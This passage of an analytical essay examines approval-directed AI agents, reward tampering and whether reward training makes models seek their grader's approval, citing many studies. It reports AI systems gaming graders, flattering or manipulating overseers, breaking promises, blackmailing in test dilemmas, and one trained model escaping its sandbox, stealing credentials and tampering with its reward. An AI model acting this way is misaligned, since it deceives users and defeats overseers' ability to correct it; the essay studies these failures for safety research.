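Christiano hoped to avoid some of this by making Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed too. Arthur would then perform a calculation because Hugh would approve of performing it, and would not search for actions that Hugh overrates. A reader of the essay objected that this only moves the errors in Hugh's ratings from Arthur's actions to the internal decisions. That seems at least partly right, because Hugh would presumably disapprove of a search for actions he misjudges, but he might well approve of a search for excellent plans, which could find the same actions. Another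 answer in the same discussion was that Hugh should be smarter than the process that proposes actions, although even a less intelligent process will find his mistakes if it searches far enough.

Recent evidence about AI agents is indirectly relevant here, because it concerns scores and automated graders rather than models of a particular overseer. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) describes tests in which the safety startup Gray Swan measured how often agents exploited loopholes to score well without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rate ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The wide spread suggests developers can do a lot to reduce this behaviour.

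A model can have a low rate on such tests without aiming at what people want. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi wrote that the same GPT-6.2 Astra was very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly but had extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one writer's assessment, though he reports that most feedback from other users was also negative.

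R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had several predictions of approval and mostly failed to act on the better ones. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer research questions from unpublished papers, and used several automated tools to review their drafts. The papers' original authors later scored the agents' work 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had given too much weight to the most lenient tool, which recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports. In their own reviews, the agents had never recommended acceptance and had raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found.

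### Understanding and caring

Language models make it possible to test how well machines predict everyday human judgements. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett recalls a story by Yudkowsky about a wish to get one's mother out of a building. The wish fails because the wisher asks only for her to be further from the building's centre, not for her to be alive and unhurt. Barnett argues that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, handled this sort of common sense well and could tell people which outcomes were good about as reliably as an average human. He thinks this matters because developers can query the model's answers and use them, which they could not do if its understanding of human values were only internal. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about those values.

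Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to "predict what a human will thumbs-up or thumbs-down". He thinks the hard part is getting human values into an AI's preferences. He compared progress on prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine.

This reply grants much of what Christiano needs, because predicting a thumbs-up is close to Arthur's central task. By definition, Arthur's predictions determine what he does, so he has no separate preferences for anyone to shape. Yudkowsky still disagrees with Christiano because he doubts that developers can build an agent that really follows Arthur's rule. Barnett's evidence does not settle this, since a model that answers moral questions well may choose its own actions on some other basis.

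Another commenter on Barnett's post thought that asking GPT-4 what is good was no more of an advance than dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers. Others replied that a stranger would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and share its information. That is a fair defence of the model's convenience, but its advice would still be about as good as an ordinary person's. Barnett considers that standard reasonable, and it is also an accepted limit of Christiano's rule.

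### When nobody can check the judgement

Common sense is a favourable test because most people agree about it and have written a great deal that reflects it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict experts' opinions of AI safety research proposals, which is harder. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other.

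The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, picked the researcher's preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. Guessing would get about 46 of the 92 pairs right, give or take 5. Fable 5 got about 55, only narrowly better than chance. The other models scored as low as 41 per cent, and none was clearly better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. This counts against Christiano's expectation that a sophisticated AI would be good at predicting approval, at least for this kind of approval.

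Some of the failures look fixable. Changing the order of the two proposals moved the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall score, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, which suggests a consistent bias more than a lack of knowledge. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs.

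A reader of *TASTE* thought that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough resources to form a considered opinion. By the reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. Fable 5 did better with more effort, scoring 48 per cent at its lowest effort setting and 60 per cent at its highest.

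The researchers' own disagreements may be a bigger problem for Christiano's reply. Their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53 per cent of the time before discussion and 49 per cent afterwards. Agreement rose to 68 per cent only among judgements that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. In 17 per cent of the disagreements, somebody had misread the proposal, which more care would fix. In 23 per cent, the researchers had different expectations about things like how well a technique would generalise, and in 21 per cent they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. Christiano's rule needs only one overseer, who might be predictable even if colleagues disagree. But if equally qualified overseers disagree this often, even a perfect prediction of Hugh's rating would be weak evidence of whether the proposal is good.

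Models do much better where experiments can test the answer. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems, with a separate coding agent to run them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's results with less than half the computing power. The estimated advantage was a factor of 2.3, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 4.37. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

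### Philosophy and long-term strategy

The computer scientist Wei Dai worries that approval gives the weakest guidance where a mistake could matter most. People judge philosophical arguments and long-term strategy badly, so their ratings are poor training data. Dai points out that experiments and real-world results help correct mistakes in technology, while philosophy has nothing comparable. Developers can therefore push machine learning much harder in technology before it goes wrong. They may also neglect philosophical ability because customers will pay more for technical ability.

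One of Dai's correspondents was more hopeful and thought an AI that cooperated with its overseer could help with philosophical problems too. It would have plenty of philosophical writing to learn from, and might develop philosophical and technical skills in roughly the same proportion as humans do. The correspondent admitted having no good arguments for this optimism. Dai replied that even if an AI seemed to be helping with philosophy, people would not know whether it was really helping or leading them astray.

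The results on research judgement fit Dai's worry, although they concern research rather than philosophy. They also weaken Christiano's safety argument in these areas. Failing gracefully depends on Hugh noticing that something is wrong, and a bad strategic decision may look fine for decades. Consulting Hugh also doesn't help much if he doesn't know the answer either.

None of this is a reason to prefer a written goal, since the same people would have to write it and could not easily revise it later. An overseer who knows that his judgement is poor can also give low ratings to anything irreversible, which takes less wisdom than judging each plan on its merits. The drawback is that his agent will sometimes wait while less cautious competitors go ahead. If Dai is right that technical progress will outrun philosophical progress, Hugh will face growing pressure to approve plans he does not understand.

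## How an incentive to influence the overseer arises

In the bridge example, Hugh's opinions were fixed and Arthur only had to predict them. A system in use affects the people who rate it, since they read its answers and live with the results. So it can get higher ratings by doing better work or by changing how people judge its work.

### Why the overseer becomes a target

When an agent is scored on the overseer's approval, any change in the overseer's opinion directly changes its score. An agent with a written goal, such as sorting parcels quickly, may also have reasons to manipulate people, for example to stop them switching it off, but their opinion of its sorting doesn't affect its score.

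An AI system may also get higher ratings by changing the overseer than by improving its work. Improving one insurance summary raises one rating, but a customer who has learned to trust the assistant uncritically may overrate every later summary. Developers can't prevent this by isolating the overseer, because someone who never sees the system's work can't rate it. Even when the thing being protected is code, Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, don't expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They instead look for designs that give the agent no reason to tamper.

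One hypothetical robot finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds. It assures its user that people who ask for rocks will enjoy great luxury in the afterlife, then asks whether the user wants rocks or diamonds. Another robot learns from rewards that its user gives by pressing a button on its head. It discovers that it can press the button itself by banging its head against a wall.

This argument holds only if training produces a system that acts to raise its score, and some researchers dispute that it does. If it does, the incentive to influence the overseer can arise even if the system has no malice and the ratings contain no mistakes.

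### The flattering assistant

Suppose an assistant can answer a customer honestly or flatter the customer. A customer whose judgement it has not affected would rate the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.3. These figures are the true approval. Flattery also raises every later rating by 1, and each customer gives a single rating after reading the answer. The assistant receives

honest answer: 0.8 + 0 = 0.8

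flattery: 0.3 + 1 = 1.3

If developers train the AI on these ratings, it learns to flatter. A more accurate reward model would not help, because it would correctly predict the 1.3 that a flattered customer reports. This problem therefore differs from the relocation objection, which is about learning the wrong standard.

Flattery lowers true approval by 0.5, so it benefits the assistant only if it adds more than that to the rating. If it added only 0.4, honesty would get a rating of 0.8 and flattery 0.7.

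Now suppose the customer rates each answer before the flattery sinks in, but comes back again and again. Flattering once loses 0.5 today and adds 1 to each later rating. With the discount factor γ, and assuming that the effect lasts, the gain is

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ),

which is more than 0.5 whenever γ is above 1/3. At γ = 0.9 the gain is 9. Collecting the rating early therefore removes the incentive only if the assistant also gives little or no weight to later ratings.

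### Finding the incentive in a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to look for such incentives in a decision problem without knowing the numerical details of the problem. It draws the problem as a causal influence diagram, in which a square is a decision, a diamond is the quantity the agent maximises, and a circle is anything else that matters. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. Any other arrow means that one thing can directly affect another. The arrows never form a loop.

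The assistant's diagram has two routes from its decision to its score:

answer → rating

answer → customer's mood → rating

To test whether the agent has a reason to control some variable X, Everitt and colleagues ask whether the effect of its decision on X makes a difference to its score. They say that there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

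Here U is the agent's score, and U(X_d) is the score it would get if X took the value that some decision d would have given it, while the agent's actual decision kept all its other effects. The assistant's best policy is to flatter, which scores 1.3. If it gave the same answer but the customer's mood were what an honest answer would have produced, it would score 0.3. Because these scores differ, the assistant has an incentive to control the customer's mood.

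They prove that a diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the score. The path is necessary because the agent gains nothing by way of X if the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the score. The limit to one decision is less restrictive than it looks, because choosing a whole policy can count as a single decision.

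A diagram can thus rule an incentive out, but it cannot prove that one is present. If a diagram allows an incentive, then some set of numbers consistent with the arrows would produce it, but the actual numbers may not. For example, if the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every situation, the agent has no reason to tamper with it, even though the path is still in the diagram. The arrows also do not show how strong an incentive is. If flattery added 0.4, the customer's mood would still affect the score, so the incentive would exist by the formal definition, but honesty would score higher. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help with such comparisons.

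A system with no incentive to influence the overseer can still do so as a by-product. The conclusion also depends on the diagram being accurate, and a designer who forgets an arrow may declare an unsafe system safe. Everitt and colleagues think this problem is smaller than it might be, because many of the arrows follow from the designers' own choices. That seems less true of the arrows into an overseer, who might hear about the system's work from a colleague or the news.

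Some paths through the overseer are harmless. An assistant that asks "Do you have children?" before recommending insurance affects what the customer says next, but the reply affects the rating only by helping the assistant choose its next answer. In Everitt and Hutter's analysis, if every path from a variable X to the reward passes through the agent's later actions, the agent can want to influence X only to get better information. They call an incentive a tampering incentive only when some path avoids those actions, as the path through the customer's mood does.

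Designers can also use the diagrams to find repairs. Everitt and colleagues consider a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect users' opinions, which affect clicks, so the system may show posts that stir up strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably. The designers could instead reward the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The system would then gain nothing by changing the user's real opinions, but it would still have a reason to find posts the user likes. However, the model must predict what the user would click with their original opinions. If it were trained on users whose opinions earlier posts had already changed, its predictions would include the effects of that manipulation.

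### Changing the calculation or changing the person

Demski divides the problem into an easy one and a hard one. In the easy problem, developers put the reward calculation in a box and build an agent to maximise whatever comes out. Once the agent learns that it can alter or replace the box, it will do so if that yields more reward.

The solution is to make the agent evaluate possible futures with the box itself, instead of predicting what the box will output. When the agent considers altering the box, it evaluates that future with the current box, which gives the change no extra value. Demski calls agents built this way observation-utility agents in *Stable Pointers to Value II*.

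The hard problem arises when developers want the agent to satisfy a person, because the agent may find it easier to change the person than to satisfy them as they are. As with the box, the solution would be to judge each plan by the person's present views, but a person is much harder to consult. Byrnes estimates in *"Act-based approval-directed agents"* that an AI doing useful work would need billions or trillions of evaluations, so a learned model would have to stand in for the person.

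Everitt has matched Demski's problems to his own categories. The easy problem corresponds to reward-function tampering, in which the agent changes how its reward is calculated. The hard problem corresponds to feedback tampering, in which the agent changes the data from which the reward function is learned. The second match is looser, because feedback tampering includes both flattering a customer and forging the customer's rating. Only flattery changes the customer's mind, and better security could prevent the forgery. Everitt's third category fits neither of Demski's problems. In it, the agent leaves the reward function and the feedback alone but tampers with the reward function's inputs, for example by gluing a picture in front of its camera.

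Collecting new ratings while the agent trains lets people correct the reward model, as with the painted smile, but it also makes feedback tampering possible, because the agent can affect its reward by influencing the people who rate it. Freezing the reward model before training the agent removes that possibility but leaves the model's errors in place. Everitt and Hutter consider continual retraining promising, but worry that the agent may influence the feedback.

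### Does an approval-directed agent avoid manipulation?

Demski presents approval-directed agents as a way around the hard problem, because they do not plan ahead to maximise total approval. Christiano makes a similar claim about the version of Arthur that learns from examples. In his essay on Arbital, he contrasts Arthur with AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent. Both agents might work out that "approval" means whatever Hugh later enters, but Christiano says Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments".

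A reader asked what would happen if some argument could brainwash Hugh into giving Arthur high ratings. Christiano replied that an action can affect Arthur's rating in two ways: it determines which action Hugh rates, and it may change the Hugh who does the rating. A reward maximiser takes both into account, while Arthur considers only the first. With the flattering assistant's numbers, the possible ratings are:

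| | Rating of honest answer | Rating of flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Customer not flattered | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Customer flattered | 1.8 | 1.3 |

The reward maximiser compares 0.8 with 1.3, because flattering the customer changes both the column and the row. Arthur compares ratings within a row. The honest answer is rated 0.5 higher in both rows, so he answers honestly whether or not he expects the customer to be in a flattered mood.

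This is a good defence, but it needs ratings of answers that the customer never received. Christiano accepts that his proposal requires them. If customers rate only the answer they got, and only after it has affected them, the data contain ratings of 0.8 for honesty and 1.3 for flattery. If Arthur learns from those data, he will flatter, even though he plans only one step ahead.

The defence also assumes that flattery raises all ratings equally. Suppose flattered customers come to dislike honesty and would rate it 0.6 instead of 1.8. If Arthur thinks he will flatter with probability p, his predictions are

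honesty: 0.8(1 − p) + 0.6p = 0.8 − 0.2p

flattery: 0.3(1 − p) + 1.3p = 0.3 + p

Flattery is the better choice once p is above about 0.42. Arthur therefore has reason to choose whichever he expects to choose, honesty or flattery. Christiano notes in his essay that Arthur's predictions depend on what he expects himself to do. In his reply to the reader, Christiano thought it was hard to know whether such an agent would be honest or flatter.

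He put more weight on two other protections. One is to define approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action did not happen. Only the top row of the table then applies, and honesty gets the higher rating however much flattery would distort Hugh's later judgement. The other is to let Arthur choose only among small actions, so that no single action contains a whole plan for taking control. The reader doubted that actions would stay small in this sense, since one network command could disable the approval terminal and start a long attack on it. The restriction also doesn't rule out flattery, because a flattering sentence is a small action.

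Christiano's claim therefore holds if the rating cannot depend on the action's effects, but it can fail if the rating comes after the action. If a system moves money or machinery, Hugh can often rate a proposal before the system acts on it. Rating before the action is harder for an assistant whose actions are answers, because the customer has to read the flattery to rate it. Developers could ask someone else to rate the answer, who has less reason to enjoy the compliments but may also know less about what the customer needs.

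Byrnes thinks human pride shows that approval can work this way. Someone who admires an honest mentor usually won't trick the mentor into thinking they are honest, even if they could get away with it. This is because they imagine the mentor's disapproval while they are still planning the trick. Byrnes acknowledges that some people would do it anyway, and does not know whether the same mechanism could make an AI safe.

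Saving the overseer's time can bring back the incentive to influence later ratings. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system that consults a human on perhaps one in 100,000 of its decisions. For every decision, it predicts what the human would say if consulted and acts on the prediction. The human's actual reply can come long after the decision, which gives the human more time to think but also gives the decision time to change the human's views. Making consultations rare does not remove this incentive, because the system still predicts what the human would say in the cases where a consultation takes place. According to the article, the arrangement does not fundamentally change whether a system has a motive to cut the human out. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues have developed decoupled approval, a training method closely related to approval-direction, to deal with this kind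 of tampering.

### Choosing questions for their answers

An agent can also steer what it learns from people without changing their opinions. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) considers agents that learn their values by asking questions. Such an agent already has some values and can predict the answers, so it may prefer some questions to others. It could ask particular people, wait until they are tired, or use ambiguous words. It could also choose between versions of a moral problem. People tend to react differently to diverting a train so that it kills one person than to pushing someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally similar. An agent that generalises from simple cases could pick whichever case leads to the rule it prefers.

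Armstrong's main example is an agent that gives equal probability to two theories: that baking cakes is good, and that killing people is good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, each worth 1 under the corresponding theory, and it can first ask which theory is right. Suppose it already knows that the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake and will bake one, for a score of 1. If it doesn't ask, it remains undecided and causes three deaths, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It therefore avoids asking. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would give up some value to get the answer.

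The agent goes wrong because it can predict the answer without letting the prediction change its values. It scores each future by the values it would hold in that future, so asking the question affects the score through the answer. If the agent treated the predicted answer as evidence, it would already favour cake and would gain nothing by staying silent.

Armstrong's first attempt at a remedy is a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics. No action a may change the probability that the agent expects to give to any theory u:

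E[P(u is correct) after a] = P(u is correct).

The agent can still learn, since an answer might move the probability from 0.5 to 0 or to 1, but the agent can't know in advance which.

This rule turns out to be too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, and will find out which is which before it acts. It expects to score 1.5 by making three of whichever is easier. Now suppose a reliable source is about to tell it that the right choice is the harder one. Cake and death remain equally likely to be right, so the rule is satisfied, but the agent's expected score falls to 1 if it listens. It therefore has a reason not to listen. Armstrong's stronger rule requires the same balance given any fact h, such as "cake is easy":

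E[P(u is correct | h) after a] = P(u is correct | h).

Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that obeys this rule, and thought it might be too strict to be useful. His alternative is to compensate the agent whenever its values change, so that it expects neither to gain nor to lose from the change. Such an agent has no reason to avoid the question about cake, but no special reason to ask it either. It would also give up anything it might value in the future for a tiny gain by its present values. Developers could add a preference for learning about values, but he warns that the agent would then no longer be indifferent to changes in its values.

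## The view that training on approval need not create a desire for approval

The flattering assistant and Armstrong's cake-baking agent both do whatever raises their score. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning probably won't produce agents like this. If Turner is right, a model trained on approval could come to value honesty or helpfulness itself. Flattering its overseer would then do nothing to further what it values.

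### What reward does to a network

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward to completing the task when it can't do both. A person like this would choose the brain's reward for eating pizza over the pizza.

His case against expecting such agents starts from how training works. In the simplest version of the methods he discusses, each action changes the network's adjustable numbers θ by the rule

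θ ← θ + α r ∇ log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes a more likely. The reward r, multiplied by a small constant α, sets the size of the change. A positive reward therefore makes the action more likely in similar situations. The rule does not require the network to represent r or to want it.

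Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at those moments, so training strengthens the parts that recognise rubbish and move it to a bin. The robot may later learn what the button does, but training has never strengthened a habit of acting to get it pressed. If the robot pressed the button itself, training would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor, so a robot that cares about tidiness has a reason not to press it. Turner thinks people mostly avoid triggering their own rewards directly for the same reason.

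Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets its reward at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for spreading genes, but people do not mainly want to spread their genes. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm ends up with the reward-maximising policy, but they assume very thorough exploration, and a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

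This argument convincingly shows that we can't assume a desire for approval by definition, but it is less convincing as a forecast. The red object and the goal are interchangeable only while they coincide, and human raters sometimes reward the wrong thing. Turner has also changed his mind about his 2022 premise that an agent would form its values before it knew anything about reward. A language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen reward-directed thinking from the start. He now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one.

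### The exchange with Demski

Turner discussed with Demski the easy and hard problems described earlier, in which an agent alters its reward calculation or the person it should satisfy. He thought both problems rested on a misunderstanding of reinforcement learning. In his view, developers should ask which rewards will strengthen the values they want, and he was confident that human feedback, used skilfully, would strengthen those values.

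Demski agreed that it is not true by definition that agents seize their reward channel, but he worried that feedback cannot rule out a model that does whatever the source of its feedback will reward. Such a model has the same advantage as the labelling hypothesis, so no pattern of rewards can favour an equally competent honest model over it, and mistaken ratings count against the honest one.

Demski gave a practical example in which developers try to prevent tampering by penalising a model whenever it alters its reward circuitry. Those penalties would not stop the model from manipulating the people who supply the rewards. He expects gaps like this wherever developers cannot write down a formal model of what they are trying to teach.

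Turner replied that timing matters as well as content. An agent might know nothing about its training and come to care about making diamonds. By the time it learns where its rewards come from, caring about diamonds already earns it those rewards, so training has little left to correct and would hardly strengthen any concern with the training process. Turner admitted that this rebuttal wasn't conclusive.

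This view is weakest where raters make mistakes. Many training methods subtract the average reward from r before each update. Suppose an honest model gets a reward of 1 on 97 out of 100 answers and 0 on the three that its raters misjudge, for an average of 0.97. Each correct rating then strengthens honesty with a weight of 0.03, while each mistaken one pushes against it with a weight of 0.97, about 32 times as much. Early honesty is therefore fairly safe where raters judge well, but it comes under the most pressure on the mistaken ratings, which are the cases that separate Demski's two models.

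Demski, with low confidence, doubted that the order of training examples matters much. Some theory of large networks suggests that training behaves almost as if every hypothesis were present from the beginning, so an example has much the same effect whenever it arrives. He thought this might hold better for language models than for reinforcement learning. Turner objected that this argument would prove too much, since an AI that cared about diamonds could discover its training process and set its own learning rate to zero, and no later reward would change it. He also rejected the idea that training selects motives by how well they predict reward, because it strengthens whatever produced the rewarded action, whether or not that predicted anything.

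Demski eventually conceded that developers might avoid some failures by establishing good values early, before a model can understand its training, but he had trouble imagining powerful tools of this kind. Turner's last example, an AI that switches off its own learning, doesn't help much with oversight because such an AI also prevents people from correcting it.

### Teaching a model the reasons

If language models know about reward from the start, developers can at least try to teach them values early too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of doing this at Anthropic. They measured how often older Claude models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

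The most direct method was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations. This cut the misbehaviour rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1 per cent. In a third dataset, the assistant faced no temptations itself but advised users on their own ethical dilemmas. Training on this dataset reduced misbehaviour as much as the larger set did, with one twenty-eighth of the text, and gave better results on a separate audit of the model's behaviour.

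Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on stories about AIs that behave well. The best mixture reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In related experiments, the gains from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

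These results fit Turner's view that a model can learn something more general than a list of rewarded actions, but they are weaker evidence about approval. In most of the experiments, the models imitated written examples and received no reward. The later reinforcement learning took place in environments designed to encourage harmlessness, where reward and good values favored the same behavior. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

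It is also unclear how deep the teaching went. After training on the documents, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. The gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product. Lindsey (2026) summarises Anthropic's experience more pessimistically in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible if good generalisation is possible but requires unusually good data, as the drop from 22 to only 15 per cent roughly suggests.

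### What models learn from rewarded cheating

A harder test of Turner's view is to reward a model for the wrong thing and see what it comes to want. In a study published in November 2025, Anthropic researchers told models about possible cheats, through prompts or synthetic documents, then trained them on coding tasks where the cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat went on to misbehave in unrelated evaluations. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* rebuilt this procedure outside Anthropic to test whether the result depended on the company's own models and training environments. It reproduced some of the effect.

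This result is bad for safety, but it is also hard to explain if reward simply installs a desire for reward, because a coding grader gives no reward for misbehaving in an unrelated evaluation. The models seem to have learned something broader about what sort of system they were. In the same study, telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable partly prevented the misbehavior from spreading. The rewarded actions are the same with or without that instruction, so reward alone cannot explain the difference in what the model learns.

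A larger experiment produced a result closer to Demski's prediction. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew were hackable. In simulated tests the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and to satisfy a grader it gave advice on making bioweapons. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire for a high score. The checkpoint that training started from never made an unauthorised attack.

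Hacker-Opus seemed aligned when no grader was apparent, or when misbehaving would not have earned a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or collect reward beyond the task in hand. So the same broad kind of training produced general misbehaviour in one study and a fairly specific pursuit of the grader's approval in the other. The hopeful version of Turner's view needs models to come to care about doing the coding tasks properly, and neither model did. But the developers had deliberately chosen environments that rewarded cheating, and a model whose raters are right 97 per cent of the time is under much less pressure to cheat.

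### Do models aim at the grader?

On a more pessimistic reading, models are learning to game their grading. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's report *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), AI agents often hard-code answers to the automated tests that check their work, or exploit the tests themselves. They reason explicitly about fooling the grader, and sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat even while referring to them.

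Turner would accept that models game their grading but dispute the motives inferred from it. A model that hard-codes the answers to a test has found an unintended way to complete its task. It need not care about the reward signal, and might ignore a chance to set that signal to its maximum. A model's written reasoning does not settle whether it wants reward. A model that writes "to get higher reward" may be loosely describing doing well, repeating what it has read about AIs, or pursuing reward as a means to something else. MIRI cites a finding that 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes contained an explicit rationale, which often seemed to present the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Written reasoning is also becoming a poorer guide to motives. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

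In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their grader and observed how the models behaved. They changed these beliefs by training the models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what the grader rewards. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt works badly, because models may recognise a test and act on what they think the tester wants.

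A shift towards the grader's supposed preference would still be ambiguous, since the model might infer that users want the same thing. So they made two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers some feature and that another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

(rate of the feature when the grader wants it) − (rate when the other authority wants it).

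To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known authority. The measure identified the right authority every time on short Python tasks, but on three other evaluations it wrongly showed the model trained to please the user leaning slightly towards the grader.

They then applied it to snapshots from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, from a run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On trivial questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The balance between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

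The most telling experiment was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its coding task only by breaking that promise.

| What the model learned from the documents | Early snapshot broke its promise | Late snapshot broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task; leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty; leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

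The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The switch in beliefs roughly doubled the odds of promise-breaking early in training and multiplied them by nearly 70 late in training. Before reading any documents, the late snapshot already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate. So learning that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty made almost no difference, while learning that the grader rewarded honesty made a very large one.

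Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that, during capabilities training, a model came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions. It often recognised that it was in an alignment test and still took the misaligned action, which suggests that it was not mainly trying to look good. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of its grader. When researchers suppressed this representation, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training, so it had presumably been using what it knew about the grader to earn reward.

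For the late o3 snapshot, this is strong evidence against the hope that training on a score makes a model value honesty itself. It is weaker evidence about finished products, which also go through safety training. The measure also counts a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. This difference may matter little to an overseer while the grader is watching, but it matters once the grader no longer has power over the model, because a model that wanted approval only as a means would then have no reason to keep earning it.

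### What would decide between the two views

Turner has said he would be proved wrong if ordinary reinforcement learning, with no instruction to pursue reward, produced a system that met two conditions. Across varied settings, it would have to choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward more than 70 per cent of the time. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal. The o3 result does not meet this standard, since the snapshot broke its promise to finish the task. Hacker-Opus comes closer because it was willing to tamper with its reward, but it appeared aligned where it saw no grader.

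That standard tests for a pure reward optimiser, but the argument about overseers doesn't require one. A model that finishes its tasks and is honest only when honesty is rewarded would not meet Turner's standard, but would still be dangerous to rely on. A more useful experiment would combine the existing ones. Developers could teach a model the reasons for honesty, as Kutasov and colleagues did, then train it in environments where dishonesty is sometimes rewarded more than honesty, and then change its beliefs about what the grader wants. If it kept its promises at about the same high rate whatever it believed, Turner's claim that early values persist would have passed a hard test. A gap between those conditions like the late o3 snapshot's would support Demski's view.

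A second copy could receive the same training in the opposite order, with the lessons about honesty last. If the two copies behaved alike, that would support Demski's suspicion that order matters little. The result might also differ by setting. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model may rely on habits of pleasing users in ordinary conversation but reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training, so developers would need to compare the copies in both settings.

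## What happens when language models are trained on people's feedback

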